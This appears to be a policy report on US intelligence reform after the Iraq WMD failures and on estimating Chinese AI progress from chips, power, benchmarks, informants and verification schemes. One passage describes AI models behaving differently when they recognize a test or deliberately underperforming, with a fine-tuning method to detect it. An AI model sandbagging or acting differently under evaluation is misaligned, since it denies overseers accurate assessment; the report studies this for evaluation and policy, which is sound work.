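The case for keeping the work inside the agencies rests on the difference between what an adversary could do and what it is doing. Suppose scientists identify 100 feasible weapons projects, and adversaries are pursuing five of them. Warnings about all 100 would be wrong 95 times. If the agencies had a source that detected four of the five real projects and wrongly flagged one in ten of the others, it would flag about 13 or 14 projects, including four real ones. Though poor by most standards, that source would raise the share of correct warnings from 5 percent to about 30 percent.

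Iraq's aluminum tubes illustrate the problem. Laboratory tests could show only whether the tubes might serve as centrifuge rotors. Knowing that Iraq had already used identical tubes in rockets was far more useful, and scientists without access to that information could have studied rotors indefinitely without learning what the tubes were for. The commission also found technical analysis too detached from adversaries' plans, and moving it further from people who study foreign governments would probably make this worse.

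Al-Qaeda's biological program supports the minority view. Microbiologists who had tried to produce an agent with simple equipment might have corrected the specialists who thought Afghanistan too poor for such work. The author conceded that the main risk is exaggeration. Scientists whose research budgets depended on a threat would be as tempted as any agency to exaggerate it.

The minority view is therefore convincing on who should judge what is possible, especially in fields such as biology where most knowledge is public, but much weaker on who should judge what a particular government is doing. The proposal for joint responsibility reflected this difference, and a pilot project could have tested that arrangement cheaply.

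### What the government set up

On June 29, 2005, three months after the commission reported, the White House said it had accepted 70 of the 74 recommendations. According to PBS News Hour's *White House Orders Intelligence Changes Based on WMD Report* (2005), the White House set three aside for further study and declined one classified proposal. One of the three was the proposal that the DNI hold agencies accountable for their failures on Iraq. Charles Robb, the commission's co-chairman, called the result a batting average of "almost .950", which counts the recommendations the White House accepted, whether or not it later carried them out.

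The table follows the main proposals that bear on technical intelligence.

| Proposal | What the government set up | What happened later |
|---|---|---|
| One leader for science, technology and weapons analysis | Separate officials for American intelligence research and for foreign technology | A National Academies panel was still asking for a single leader in 2022 |
| Mission managers | 15 National Intelligence Managers by 2013 | Merged with analysis inside the National Intelligence Council |
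| National Counter Proliferation Center | Opened in 2005, and took on biosecurity during the COVID-19 pandemic | Cut back in 2025, with its core functions moved elsewhere |
| Long-term analysis unit | The Strategic Futures Group had a similar purpose | Abolished in 2025 |
| Open-source directorate at the CIA | Open Source Center | Replaced by the Open Source Enterprise |
| Research money under the DNI's control | Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA) | Told in 2025 to favor near-term problems |
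| Sponsored research institute and biology programs | Unclear whether anyone created them as proposed | Unclear |

On the first proposal, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) defined the job of its science and technology chief in January 2006, in *Intelligence Community Policy Memorandum Number 2005-800-1* (2006). The chief would help plan research, advise on budgets, help recruit scientists, and oversee the Intelligence Science Board, but had no specific duty to improve analysis of foreign technology or weapons. The chief would also lead a committee of the agencies' principal science officers. The memorandum identified five of them by post, and all five ran research or technical collection, not analysis.

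ODNI had appointed a leader for science and technology, but the job was mainly to develop better tools for American spies. The commission had wanted someone to find out why analysts misjudged other countries' technology. The two jobs need some of the same people, and the leader could have helped analysts by recruiting scientists, but success in developing tools does not show that the analysis improved.

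IARPA, which ODNI founded soon afterward, was also mainly concerned with American capabilities. It funds research that may take years to become useful, which the commission had argued individual agencies might neglect. The Intelligence Science Board supported IARPA's creation in a November 2006 study, though the Federation of American Scientists judged the study "largely derivative" of earlier ones and mostly without original analysis.

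The DNI closed the Board in 2010, after eight years. It had been a standing group of independent scientists with access to classified information, which is roughly what the commission wanted more of. Its record also shows the limits of such a group, since it described the problem of technical analysis in 2004 and again in 2006 but had no power to make anyone act.

A national commission on intelligence research and development, authorized by Congress, published its *Report of the National Commission* in 2013. It found only a "limited effort" to understand adversaries' research plans, especially outside the military. By then the DNI had a National Intelligence Manager for science and technology, whose job was to assess scientific developments around the world. The position was close to the leadership role the Robb-Silberman Commission had asked for, but the 2013 commission thought the manager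 paid too little attention to private industry, where many of the advances were happening.

The agencies also had trouble telling the 2013 commission what research they were funding and planning. The commission made four broad recommendations: do more scientific and technical intelligence and use it to plan research, combine different kinds of intelligence sooner, give research leaders more power, and make better use of outside talent. It specifically proposed a corps of mostly part-time scientists, engineers and entrepreneurs, much like the part-time biologists of 2005.

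The 2013 commission set first-year goals, which made its advice easier to check, but most of them only required the agencies to set something up. For example, the agencies were to create an "appropriately sized" group for scientific and technical intelligence, but the commission did not say what size that was. An agency could have met this goal without learning anything new about a foreign laboratory. Two commissioners were well placed to follow up. Stephanie O'Sullivan was the DNI's principal deputy at the time, and Dan Coats, then a senator, became DNI in 2017.

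*Improving the Intelligence Community's Leveraging of the Full Science and Technology Ecosystem* (2022), a National Academies report, found that the work was still divided. ODNI's director of science and technology concentrated on American capabilities, while two smaller offices under a different deputy studied foreign technology. The panel thought this split made it harder to see the whole field, and described the director as "more coordinator than leader". Research managers complained that meetings of the science committee had managed only to "skim the surface", although some thought a recent revival was making the committee much more useful.

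The panel recommended a chief technology and innovation officer, who would report directly to the DNI and whose duties would include coordinating intelligence on foreign technology. This was meant to remedy the coordinator's lack of power, but the new officer would mainly be more senior and would not control the agencies' budgets or priorities. The panel relied on its members' experience, interviews with research managers, and two workshops, which are good sources on how the offices worked together but poor evidence of whether analysts had become better at judging foreign programs.

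Some reforms lasted. In 2007 the DNI issued common standards that required analysts to describe their sources, state their uncertainty and consider alternatives. Staff exchanges between agencies also became more common. The commission had asked for these exchanges because analysts often did not know who was doing similar work elsewhere. One research manager told the National Academies that about 20 percent of staff were typically on assignment at another agency, and some agencies required such experience for promotion.

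The Board's idea of rotating outside scientists also became partly workable. Agencies could borrow researchers under a federal exchange program, and the CIA announced a technology fellows program in 2021. But the National Academies noted that outside scientists did not always understand intelligence work and that intelligence officers did not always understand science. Some clearances also require holders to submit writing for government review for life, which makes even a temporary post unattractive to an academic.

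### The cuts of 2025 and 2026

In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then DNI, announced a reorganization that reversed several of these changes. She argued in ODNI's *Fact Sheet* that the office had become bloated and politicized. Axios' *Tulsi Gabbard green-lights plans to slash ODNI staff* (2025) reported that the staff would fall from nearly 2,000 in February to about 1,300, a cut of roughly 35 percent. ODNI put the planned reduction at nearly 50 percent and later put it at 40 percent on its *Transparency* page.

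Gabbard cut back the proliferation center, by then called the National Counterproliferation and Biosecurity Center, arguing that parts of the National Intelligence Council already followed intelligence on weapons of mass destruction. ODNI expected to save about $29 million a year. Some work may well have been duplicated, but the center was created to coordinate collection and analysis across agencies, which is a different job from following the intelligence. ODNI said the center's core functions would continue inside the council and the DNI's staff for integrating intelligence, so the effect depends on how many people and how much authority moved with them.

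ODNI also merged mission management with analysis inside the council, which it said would improve coordination. The commission had separated the two so that managers could judge disputes without having a position of their own. A merged office may be faster and cheaper, and its managers will probably understand the analysis better, but they will also have more reason to defend it.

ODNI closed the Strategic Futures Group, which it said was meant to be the council's long-range forecasting arm. The group's main product was a public report on global trends every four years, so it never quite matched the unit the commission had imagined, in which weapons analysts could spend two years on one hard problem. ODNI accused the group of neglecting its purpose and of breaking professional standards to promote a political agenda in a draft report, but quoted nothing from the draft. ODNI also abolished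 the External Research Council, which was less than a year old, and said its members had brought outside political biases into intelligence work.

IARPA survived, but Gabbard told it to invest in solutions to near-term problems instead of long-term ideas that might never matter to the agencies. This should produce useful results sooner, but it removes much of the reason for having IARPA. The commission wanted the DNI to have separate research money because individual agencies already paid for work that served their immediate needs. The commission had also proposed the National Intelligence University as a common school for the agencies. ODNI transferred its programs to the military's National Defense University.

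Gabbard mostly cut coordination, long-range study and shared training. The analysts who assess foreign weapons work mainly in the individual agencies, so their capability could have survived the cuts if these offices had contributed little to it. ODNI published figures for staff and money saved, but no evidence of how much the offices had contributed. Seven months before the reorganization, the Special Competitive Studies Project, a Washington policy group, had proposed five goals for US intelligence in its *Memo to the President for Intelligence* (2025), which put better collection and analysis on foreign technology first.

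### Whether the agencies got better

A new office is easy to verify because it has a name, a budget and a director. A better capability produces more accurate judgments, or at least judgments whose stated uncertainty is right. To measure improvement, the agencies would have to record how likely analysts thought each conclusion was and compare those estimates with later events. Conclusions that analysts call 80 percent likely should turn out to be true about 80 percent of the time.

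It is hard to measure whether the reforms made technical intelligence more accurate. Suppose analysts were right 70 percent of the time before the reforms and 80 percent afterward. By the usual statistical standards, an evaluator would need roughly 300 judgments from each period that had since been shown to be right or wrong to be reasonably sure of detecting the difference. Foreign governments seldom open their weapons programs to inspection, so the agencies may never have that many for nuclear weapons. They could instead score smaller predictions, such as whether a country will test a missile of a certain range within a year, or whether a plant will start operating by a certain date. That would still leave accuracy on hidden programs, the hardest cases, mostly unmeasured.

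The Board's suggestion of reopening old cases could help with those. An evaluator could remove the names and dates from an old file, give it to several teams, and see whether they reached a better answer than the original analysts. The aluminum tubes file is too famous for this, but the agencies have less familiar ones. The test would show whether analysts now seek out the right expert and consider a harmless explanation, but not whether they would do so under the pressure of an approaching war.

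The agencies could also draw evidence from everyday work by tracking how often an outside review changed a draft, how long analysts took to find a specialist in another agency, how many reports still cited a withdrawn source, and how many technical analysts spent most of their time on their own specialties. None of these measures would prove that the final judgments are better, but each corresponds to a known failure on Iraq or Libya and would be difficult to improve merely by renaming an office.

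Public evidence of this kind is thin and mostly discouraging. In 2004 the Board asked for a count of technical analysts and their specialties, and in 2005 the Robb-Silberman Commission asked for a directory of all analysts' skills. In 2013 the research commission was still telling the agencies to document their critical scientific skills and find a way to track them. Hiring times also changed little. The Robb-Silberman Commission wrote that joining an intelligence agency could take more than a year, and in 2022 the National Academies wrote that security investigations and other delays could take many months or even years.

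These complaints come from panels whose job was to find problems, and panels tend to repeat their predecessors. Successes are also more likely than failures to remain secret. The agencies may have become better at judging foreign weapons without outsiders being able to tell. ODNI could settle part of the question by publishing how often its analysts' probability estimates proved accurate, without naming a country or a source.

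## Estimating a foreign AI program from chips, power and released models

Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, comes mostly from companies in the United States and China. To train such a model, a company uses computers to process huge amounts of text and adjust billions of numbers inside the model, called parameters, until it can answer questions, write software and do other tasks. This takes thousands of specialized chips running for weeks or months. An American analyst assessing a Chinese company's progress can therefore look for chips and electricity, much as earlier analysts looked for centrifuge parts.

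Analysts can often test the finished models as well. Most Chinese AI companies publish the trained parameters, or weights, of their models, according to *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for the commission that advises Congress on economic and security relations with China. Anyone can download and run these open-weight models. Even so, *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (Axios, 2026) called China's progress one of the biggest unknowns in AI security.

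### Chips and data centers

A Chinese company can buy foreign chips where US export controls allow it, buy Chinese chips from makers such as Huawei, rent time on chips in another country, or use smuggled ones. Legal sales appear in sellers' accounts and customs records. A few factories make the Chinese chips, but outsiders have to guess how many of those chips work. Chips rented abroad never enter China, so they leave no import record.

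Smuggling sometimes leaves traces in trade statistics. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, a newsletter from the research group Epoch AI, reported trade data suggesting that smugglers had moved $3 billion of chips to China through Malaysia. That would be 75,000 chips if each cost $40,000, including its share of the server, or 50,000 if each cost $60,000. Trade data cannot show who ended up with the chips, which might be split among dozens of buyers, each with too few for a large training run.

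Even when chips are acquired legally, a country's stock sets only an upper limit on its largest training run, and the actual run may be far smaller. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs of Google and Meta together probably use less than half of the world's AI computing power. Other companies use the rest for cloud services, advertising and smaller models.

Large data centers are easy to see from above. Nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, so a site needs cooling in proportion to its power. Photographs of the cooling units, substation and backup generators give a fair idea of capacity. The photographs don't show whether the building is full, which chips it contains, or what the chips are doing. A data center that trains AI models looks much like one that handles online shopping, and analysts had the same trouble telling Iraqi weapons plants from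 civilian ones.

### A worked example

Suppose that photographs show a new data center with equipment for 100 megawatts. An analyst can convert this into training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model:

number of chips × operations per second × share of top speed achieved × seconds of training

Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip from 2022, draws up to 700 watts. A server with eight of them draws up to 10.2 kilowatts, or nearly 1.3 kilowatts per chip, and cooling brings the total to about 1.4 kilowatts per chip. A 100-megawatt site can therefore power about 71,000 chips. In the number format that developers commonly use for training, each chip can perform just under 10^15 operations a second. If the chips achieve 35 percent of that speed for 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, the site performs about 2 × 10^26 operations.

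The 35 percent looks reasonable when compared with a run whose details are public. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it trained its V3 model in about 2.8 million chip-hours on the H800, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China with slower links between chips. At top speed, the chips would have performed about 10^25 operations in that time. DeepSeek also published the model's design and the amount of text it used. These imply that training took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, so the chips ran at about a third of their top speed.

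Epoch AI uses these two methods, counting chips and counting operations, to estimate compute for models whose developers do not disclose it. It prefers to count operations when it has enough information, because hardware estimates typically need assumptions. An analyst who has only a photograph of a roof has to use the hardware method, so the estimate depends heavily on those assumptions.

| Assumption | Starting value | Low value | High value | Resulting compute (10^26 operations) |
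|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of chip | H100 | Slower Chinese chip, similar to Huawei's Ascend 910C (0.8 × 10^15 operations a second, 1.6 kilowatts) | Nvidia's newer B200 (2.3 × 10^15 operations a second, 2 kilowatts) | 1.4 to 3.1 |
| Share of top speed | 35% | 20% | 50% | 1.1 to 2.8 |
| Length of training | 90 days | 45 days | 180 days | 1.0 to 3.9 |
| Share of the site used | 100% | 25% | 100% | 0.5 to 1.9 |

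The estimate runs from about 10^25 operations, with every assumption at its low value, to about 9 × 10^26, with every assumption at its high value. This 90-fold range exaggerates the uncertainty, because unrelated errors partly cancel. If each range in the table covers nine cases in ten and the errors are independent, the range for the total is about tenfold. But the errors may not be independent. For example, a government that hid a training run inside an ordinary commercial data center could lead an analyst to underestimate both the share of the site in use and the length of the run.

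Those two assumptions also have the widest ranges, and photographs cannot settle them. AI companies rarely disclose such details, even in the United States. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how the company divides its compute among different uses, on the grounds that the world cannot see what happens inside AI labs.

### Why compute is a poor guide to capability

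An analyst who knew a company's compute exactly would still need to know how well the company used it. Algorithmic progress lets developers reach the same capability with less training compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., December 2025) estimates that this efficiency improves about sixfold a year.

At that rate, 2 × 10^26 operations are equivalent to only about 3 × 10^25 at the current frontier if a company's methods are a year out of date, and to 1.2 × 10^27 if they are a year ahead of everyone else's. An analyst whose estimate of a company's methods could be off by a year in either direction faces a 36-fold range, even with a perfect count of the chips. Combined with the tenfold uncertainty about hardware, the range grows to about seventyfold.

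Outsiders have made errors of this kind about American companies, which were not trying to deceive a foreign intelligence service. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that public estimates of the compute behind the company's Claude models had typically been too high (Kaplan 2026). Most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations, he said. Anthropic had earlier told an outside writer that its Sonnet 3.7 model was not a 10^26-operation model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train (Willison 2025).

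An overestimate of one company's compute can lead to an underestimate of another company's abilities. Suppose analysts think an American model took 3 × 10^26 operations to train when it took 10^26. They know how capable the model is, so they conclude that American methods are a third as efficient as they really are. The two mistakes cancel as long as the analysts discuss only that company. But if a Chinese company has similar methods and enough chips for only 10^26 operations, the analysts will wrongly conclude that it cannot match the American model.

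In *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) called Kaplan's figures really bad news for international agreements that depend on monitoring large clusters of chips, since smaller, unmonitored clusters might soon be dangerous too. Vladimir Nesov replied that Anthropic's statement covered only most of its models, so the largest ones may well have used more. Nesov reads the statement correctly, which limits the claim, but a government worried about hidden programs would still care that several near-frontier models needed so little.

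Two models trained with the same total compute can differ greatly, depending on how their developers divided it between two stages. The first is pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, and the second is reinforcement learning, in which it practices tasks and is rewarded for success. For OpenAI's o1, an early model trained to reason through problems, Epoch AI estimated that the second stage likely used less than 10 percent as much compute as the pretraining of GPT-4o, yet each operation did far more to improve the model. Epoch AI also found that developers were increasing compute for this stage about tenfold every three to five months.

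These are new versions of the mistake analysts made about Libya's centrifuge purchases.

### Testing Chinese models

Analysts can measure what a released model can do without estimating the chips and power behind it. The US government does this mainly through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office in the Commerce Department. In September 2025 CAISI published a comparison of three DeepSeek models and four American ones on 19 benchmarks (standard sets of test problems). The best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost every benchmark. The gap was largest in software engineering and cyber tasks, where the American model solved over 20 percent more.

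CAISI extended its method when it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. It borrowed a technique from school examination design, treating each model as a student and each problem as an exam question. Every model has an ability, θ, and every problem has a difficulty, δ. The probability that a model solves a problem is 1 / (1 + e^(δ − θ)), so it has an even chance when its ability equals the problem's difficulty. CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, giving equal weight to cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics.

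CAISI (2026) reports ability on a scale where 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten. DeepSeek V4 scored 800, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 999 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a problem that V4 would solve half the time, Opus 4.6 would succeed about 76 percent of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93 percent. CAISI concluded that V4 performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier. In DeepSeek's own tests, V4 matched models only two months old.

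CAISI attributed the difference to the choice of tests. DeepSeek chose which benchmarks to report, while CAISI committed to a set in advance and included problems that were not public. Developers may have trained their models on published questions, deliberately or not, which would make the scores overstate the models' abilities.

A similar disagreement followed the release of GLM-5.2 by the Beijing company Z.ai on June 16, 2026. Z.ai placed it roughly between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in coding, and Axios reported that it had impressed prominent people in Silicon Valley. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found its overall ability similar to that of GPT-5.2, from December 2025, and its cyber ability similar to that of Opus 4.6, from February 2026. CAISI thought it was probably the most capable open-weight model when it was released. The table gives some of the assessment's scores,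 in percent.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High school competition mathematics (SMT 2025) | 98 | 96 | 96 | 99 |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 91 | 90 | 91 | 96 |
| Fixing faults in public software (SWE-Bench Verified) | 75 | 74 | 87 | 81 |
| Moving software to another programming language (PortBench, not public) | 42 | 44 | 61 | 78 |
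| Hacking puzzles (CTF-Archive) | 39 | 32 | 48 | 71 |
| Exploiting flaws in a browser component (ExploitBench) | 21 | Not tested | 38 | 41 |

The Chinese models match the American ones on mathematics and science, where every model scores near the top of the scale and has little room to improve. They trail by a wide margin on PortBench, which is private, and this is consistent with their developers having trained on public questions. But they also trail by a wide margin on the hacking puzzles and ExploitBench, which are public, so training on public questions cannot be the whole explanation. All three tests require a model to work through a long task with many steps, and it seems likely that the Chinese models really were weaker at such tasks. CAISI had found something similar in November 2025 with Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It scored 93 percent on the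 mathematics test against GPT-5's 92 percent, but 40 percent against 74 percent on a cyber test.

CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 is more trustworthy than a company's announcement for several reasons. CAISI downloaded the weights and ran the model on its own servers, so Z.ai had no control over what was tested. It then reproduced some of Z.ai's published scores to check that it had set the model up properly. It also used a prompt that Z.ai recommends for mathematics. Without that prompt, scores were 5 to 10 percent lower, which would have understated the model's ability.

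In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3, another Moonshot AI model, on cyber attacks alone. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Kimi K3 scored 32 percent on ExploitBench and GLM-5.2 scored 24 percent. Kimi K3 did not gain the ability to run its own code on the target, the most serious outcome, in any of 41 tasks, while the strongest models did so in 20 on average.

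The testers also gave Kimi K3 a simulated company network to attack in 32 steps, a job that would take a human expert about 20 hours. It reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models, and it finished the attack in one of ten attempts. With so few attempts, one success is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from below 1 percent to about 45 percent. The network had no defenders, so finishing the attack shows that a model can break into a small, poorly protected network. A hostile government would want a model that can do much more.

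The testers called this assessment preliminary. Moonshot AI had not yet published the weights, and the way it hosted the model limited which tests they could run. Their overall cyber score for Kimi K3 is based only on ExploitBench. GLM-5.2 scored 21 percent on that benchmark in CAISI's assessment two weeks earlier and 24 percent in this one, so the same test on the same model can produce slightly different results.

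The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, urged the Commerce Department to publish a security assessment within 72 hours of each major Chinese release, according to a translated summary in *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site Huxiu. CAISI's full report on GLM-5.2 came 22 days after the model's release, and its narrow report on Kimi K3 took a week. A three-day assessment would probably have to rely on a few automated tests and the developer's own figures. Developers' figures have made Chinese models look stronger than CAISI found them to be.

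CAISI's position within the government is a reason for some caution. When it published the first DeepSeek results, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick declared that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". A testing office has the same problem as an intelligence agency when its superiors want a particular answer. CAISI's later reports are evidence that it can publish less welcome results. In 2025 it found that DeepSeek's models cost more to use than a comparable American one, but in 2026 it found that V4 cost less than the closest American equivalent on five of seven benchmarks.

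### How far behind the Chinese models are

Most estimates from 2026 put the best released Chinese models four to eight months behind the best American ones, though some published ranges are wider. Epoch AI, which combines many benchmarks into one index, found that Chinese models had trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. The Center for a New American Security estimated three to 12 months. CAISI's comparisons imply a gap of about eight months for DeepSeek V4, six for GLM-5.2 overall and four for GLM-5.2 in cyber attacks.

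Some of the variation is real, since models came out at different times and are better at some subjects than others. Some also comes from comparing different groups of models. Epoch AI's seven-month figure compares Chinese models with the frontier. Its four-month figure, an average since January 2026, compares open-weight models from any country with closed ones, whose weights the developers keep private. A reader who mistook the second figure for an update of the first would think China had nearly halved its lag.

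The estimated lag also depends on how one compares models released months apart. Suppose the best American models scored 110 in April and 130 in July, and a Chinese model scores 115 in September. Comparing it with the April model gives a lag of five months, and comparing it with the July model gives two. Drawing a straight line between the two American scores gives a little over four. The blogger scaling01 described these three methods in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* and preferred fitting smooth trend lines. That is probably the fairest method, although the result depends on which models are included.

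Converting a gap in points into a gap in months causes another disagreement. On Epoch AI's index, open-weight models were eight points behind the frontier. The frontier has risen 14 points a year since September 2024, so eight points should equal about seven months, but Epoch AI measured four. The most likely explanation is that the frontier moves in jumps. If the best closed model had scored 150 until four months ago, and its successor scored 160, an open-weight model that scored 152 today would be eight points behind but only four months behind.

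A gap in test scores is even less informative. Caixin Global (2026) reported a Stanford University finding that 2.7 percent separated the top American and Chinese models, and described this as near parity. A gap that small can represent many months of work if every model scores above 90 percent on the test, but it might represent only a few weeks if the test is harder.

All these figures use release dates, which companies choose. If an American company tests a finished model for three months before releasing it and a Chinese company releases its model immediately, the Chinese company is three months further behind than release dates suggest. If the Chinese company does not release its best model, it is closer than the dates suggest. Expectations also change quickly. In late November, Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the lag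 could reach nine months, and blamed US export controls and a crackdown on copying American models.

### What the tests miss

CAISI can test only the models it can obtain. If a Chinese company or military laboratory keeps a model private, testers cannot examine it, and they cannot infer its strength from the models other companies release. Even a short delay in release holds up testing. UK AISI planned to wait until Moonshot AI published Kimi K3's weights before running its full set of cyber tests on the model. If Chinese companies stopped publishing weights, outsiders would lose their best evidence within months, because tests of old models are little help in assessing new ones.

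Good test results can also lead analysts to overestimate the company behind a model, because the company may have trained it on the answers of a stronger one, a method called distillation. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. The committee was investigating Chinese AI to propose measures against it, so it had little reason to understate the problem.

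Whether distillation matters depends on what the analyst wants to know. A distilled model that can attack a computer network is just as dangerous as an original one, but its test results are much weaker evidence that the company could stay at the frontier without American models to copy. The Decoder suggested that distillation might explain why Kimi K3 did so poorly at exploiting software flaws. One possible reason is that American companies block many such requests, which would leave fewer useful answers to copy. If this explanation is right, Chinese models should trail American ones by a consistently wider gap on subjects that American companies restrict than on subjects they don't, which an analyst could check.

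A model may also behave differently when it recognizes a test. It may be more careful than usual, which would hide a security problem, or perform worse than it can. The House committee warned that Chinese models' behavior and security could differ in ways that ordinary evaluations may not detect. Testers can look for deliberate underperformance in an open-weight model by giving it a little extra training on similar problems. A model that already had the ability should improve much faster than one that has to learn it. Testers cannot do this when a company offers the model only through its own servers.

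Refusals also make a model's scores too low. CAISI switched off the external safety filters on the American models to measure their full ability, but it left in place the refusals that developers had trained into every model. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove those refusals, so CAISI's scores are closer to a minimum for what a determined user could do with GLM-5.2. But training on public questions would make the scores too high, and nobody has measured which error is larger.

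### People, papers and insiders

Analysts can also track researchers. The Next Web (2026) reported that the number of AI scholars moving to the United States had fallen 89 percent since 2017, with most of the fall in the last year. Over several years, figures like these can show where skilled people prefer to work, and staff lists or job advertisements can show that a company is building a particular kind of team. Analysts cannot tell from this evidence what the team has achieved, and they can mistake its purpose, as they did with the staff of Iraq's planned magnet factory. They might notice a similar error about an AI team when the company released its next model, but a team that publishes nothing could be misjudged for years.

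Research papers are more useful than staff lists because they describe methods, which are an analyst's largest uncertainty. DeepSeek's paper on V3 contained enough detail for outsiders to compare two independent estimates of the model's compute. Agreement between the estimates is good evidence that the company reported the final training run honestly, but it does not show how much compute went into earlier experiments, which the reported figure left out. Companies also choose what to publish and may leave out their most valuable methods. If other researchers cannot reproduce an efficiency that a company claims, an analyst would have to find out whether the claim is false or the paper omits something important.

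Analysts would learn more from pretraining loss than from most papers. It measures how well a model predicts text before the later stages of training, and developers can use it to forecast how strong the model will be at the end of pretraining. OpenAI published its loss figures over time in November 2026, and Anthropic followed in December. An outsider could use such figures to follow a company's progress without knowing its compute. But Kaplan pointed out that companies rarely publish their loss figures, and that loss doesn't measure the large gains developers have been making with reinforcement learning.

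An informant inside a company could in principle answer almost everything that satellites and tests leave open, including how much compute a model took, how well an unreleased model performs, and when the next one is due. A recent inquiry with a company's full cooperation gives some idea of how much an insider might learn. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. It found that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were also very uncertain about it. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

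An informant in a Chinese company would have worse access than METR, and might understand only one team's work. Analysts would have to decide how far to trust the informant, and the Curveball case shows that they should not rely on detail and technical plausibility. With AI, they can use a check that was missing in Iraq. They can ask the informant to predict something specific, such as the size of the next model or its score on a test that is not yet public, and compare the prediction with the release a few months later. An informant who is right several times about things outsiders could not have guessed deserves more trust about secret projects. But a company could still feed the informant accurate details about models it plans to release and false ones about models it keeps secret.

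### Looking for a secret project

The same calculation that works for a 100-megawatt data center suggests that a smaller project would be hard to find. One H100 running at 35 percent of its top speed performs about 2.7 × 10^21 operations in 90 days. Training DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 operations, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). About 1,500 H100s could do that in 90 days using only 2 megawatts, and the building that held them would not stand out in satellite images. The 75,000 chips that might have reached China through Malaysia would be enough for about 50 projects of that size.

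DeepSeek-R1 is now far behind the frontier. But if methods improved sixfold a year for two years, 4 × 10^24 operations in early 2027 would achieve roughly what 1.4 × 10^26 would have in early 2025. A hidden project could therefore stay small and still become more capable each year.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommended that governments track chips more than search for secret data centers. Only a few companies make advanced chips, so an inspector could count them at the factory, while a developer could spread training across many ordinary-looking buildings. Inspectors would visit data centers, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none were removed. Later chips might report their location by answering signals from servers around the world, with the reply time limiting how far away a chip could be. Because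 nothing travels faster than light, a chip that replied within a thousandth of a second could be no more than about 150 kilometers from the server. Someone who extracted the chip's secret key could fake the reply, so the method depends on chips that resist tampering.

Scher and Thiergart also proposed ways to check what known chips were doing. Owners could log every task, and inspectors could rerun some of the tasks to check the log. Governments could limit how much data flows in and out of each group of chips, since a group with a slow outside connection can still answer users' questions but cannot easily join others in a large training run. Both proposals need a government's consent, and most of the technology still needed years of development in 2024.

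The later proposal by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues goes further, banning training runs above 10^24 operations and requiring approval for those above 10^22. At the speeds in the worked example, about 370 chips could reach the higher limit in 90 days, using half a megawatt. The proposal would also forbid keeping more than 16 H100-equivalent chips outside monitored sites, but 16 such chips would pass the lower limit in three weeks. To find hidden chips, it combines supply records, mandatory reporting, monitoring of electricity use, intelligence gathering, surprise inspections and whistleblowers, since any one of them could fail. Scher and Thiergart thought whistleblowers and interviews were likely to work, and these are among the few methods that do not depend on the size of the project.

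Without an agreement, American analysts would have supply records, photographs, intercepted messages and informants, roughly what they had in Iraq. As with Iraq's mobile plants, a fruitless search should make them think a secret project is less likely, by an amount that depends on the project's size. Suppose they start with a 50 percent chance that a project exists. If a search would find a 100-megawatt project nine times out of ten, finding nothing lowers that chance to about 9 percent. If the project needs only 2 megawatts and the search would find it one time in twenty, the chance falls only to about 49 percent.

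## Who assesses foreign AI for the US government

The intelligence agencies, the Commerce and Energy Departments, and the White House split the job of assessing foreign AI. They have received three sets of public instructions since 2024, and only the latest, from June 2026, makes one official responsible.

### What two presidents ordered

Biden's (2024) *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* gave agencies long instructions on AI, but few of them concerned how good foreign models were. It told White House staff and ODNI to review intelligence priorities within 90 days so that agencies would get better at noticing foreign threats to American AI companies and chipmakers. It also called for a list of points in the AI supply chain that foreign governments could disrupt. *The National Security Memorandum on Artificial Intelligence*,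 from Georgetown University's CSET, likewise describes the priorities as being about threats to the American chip industry. An agency could have done all of this well without learning what any Chinese company was building. A classified annex on countering adversaries' use of AI may have asked for more.

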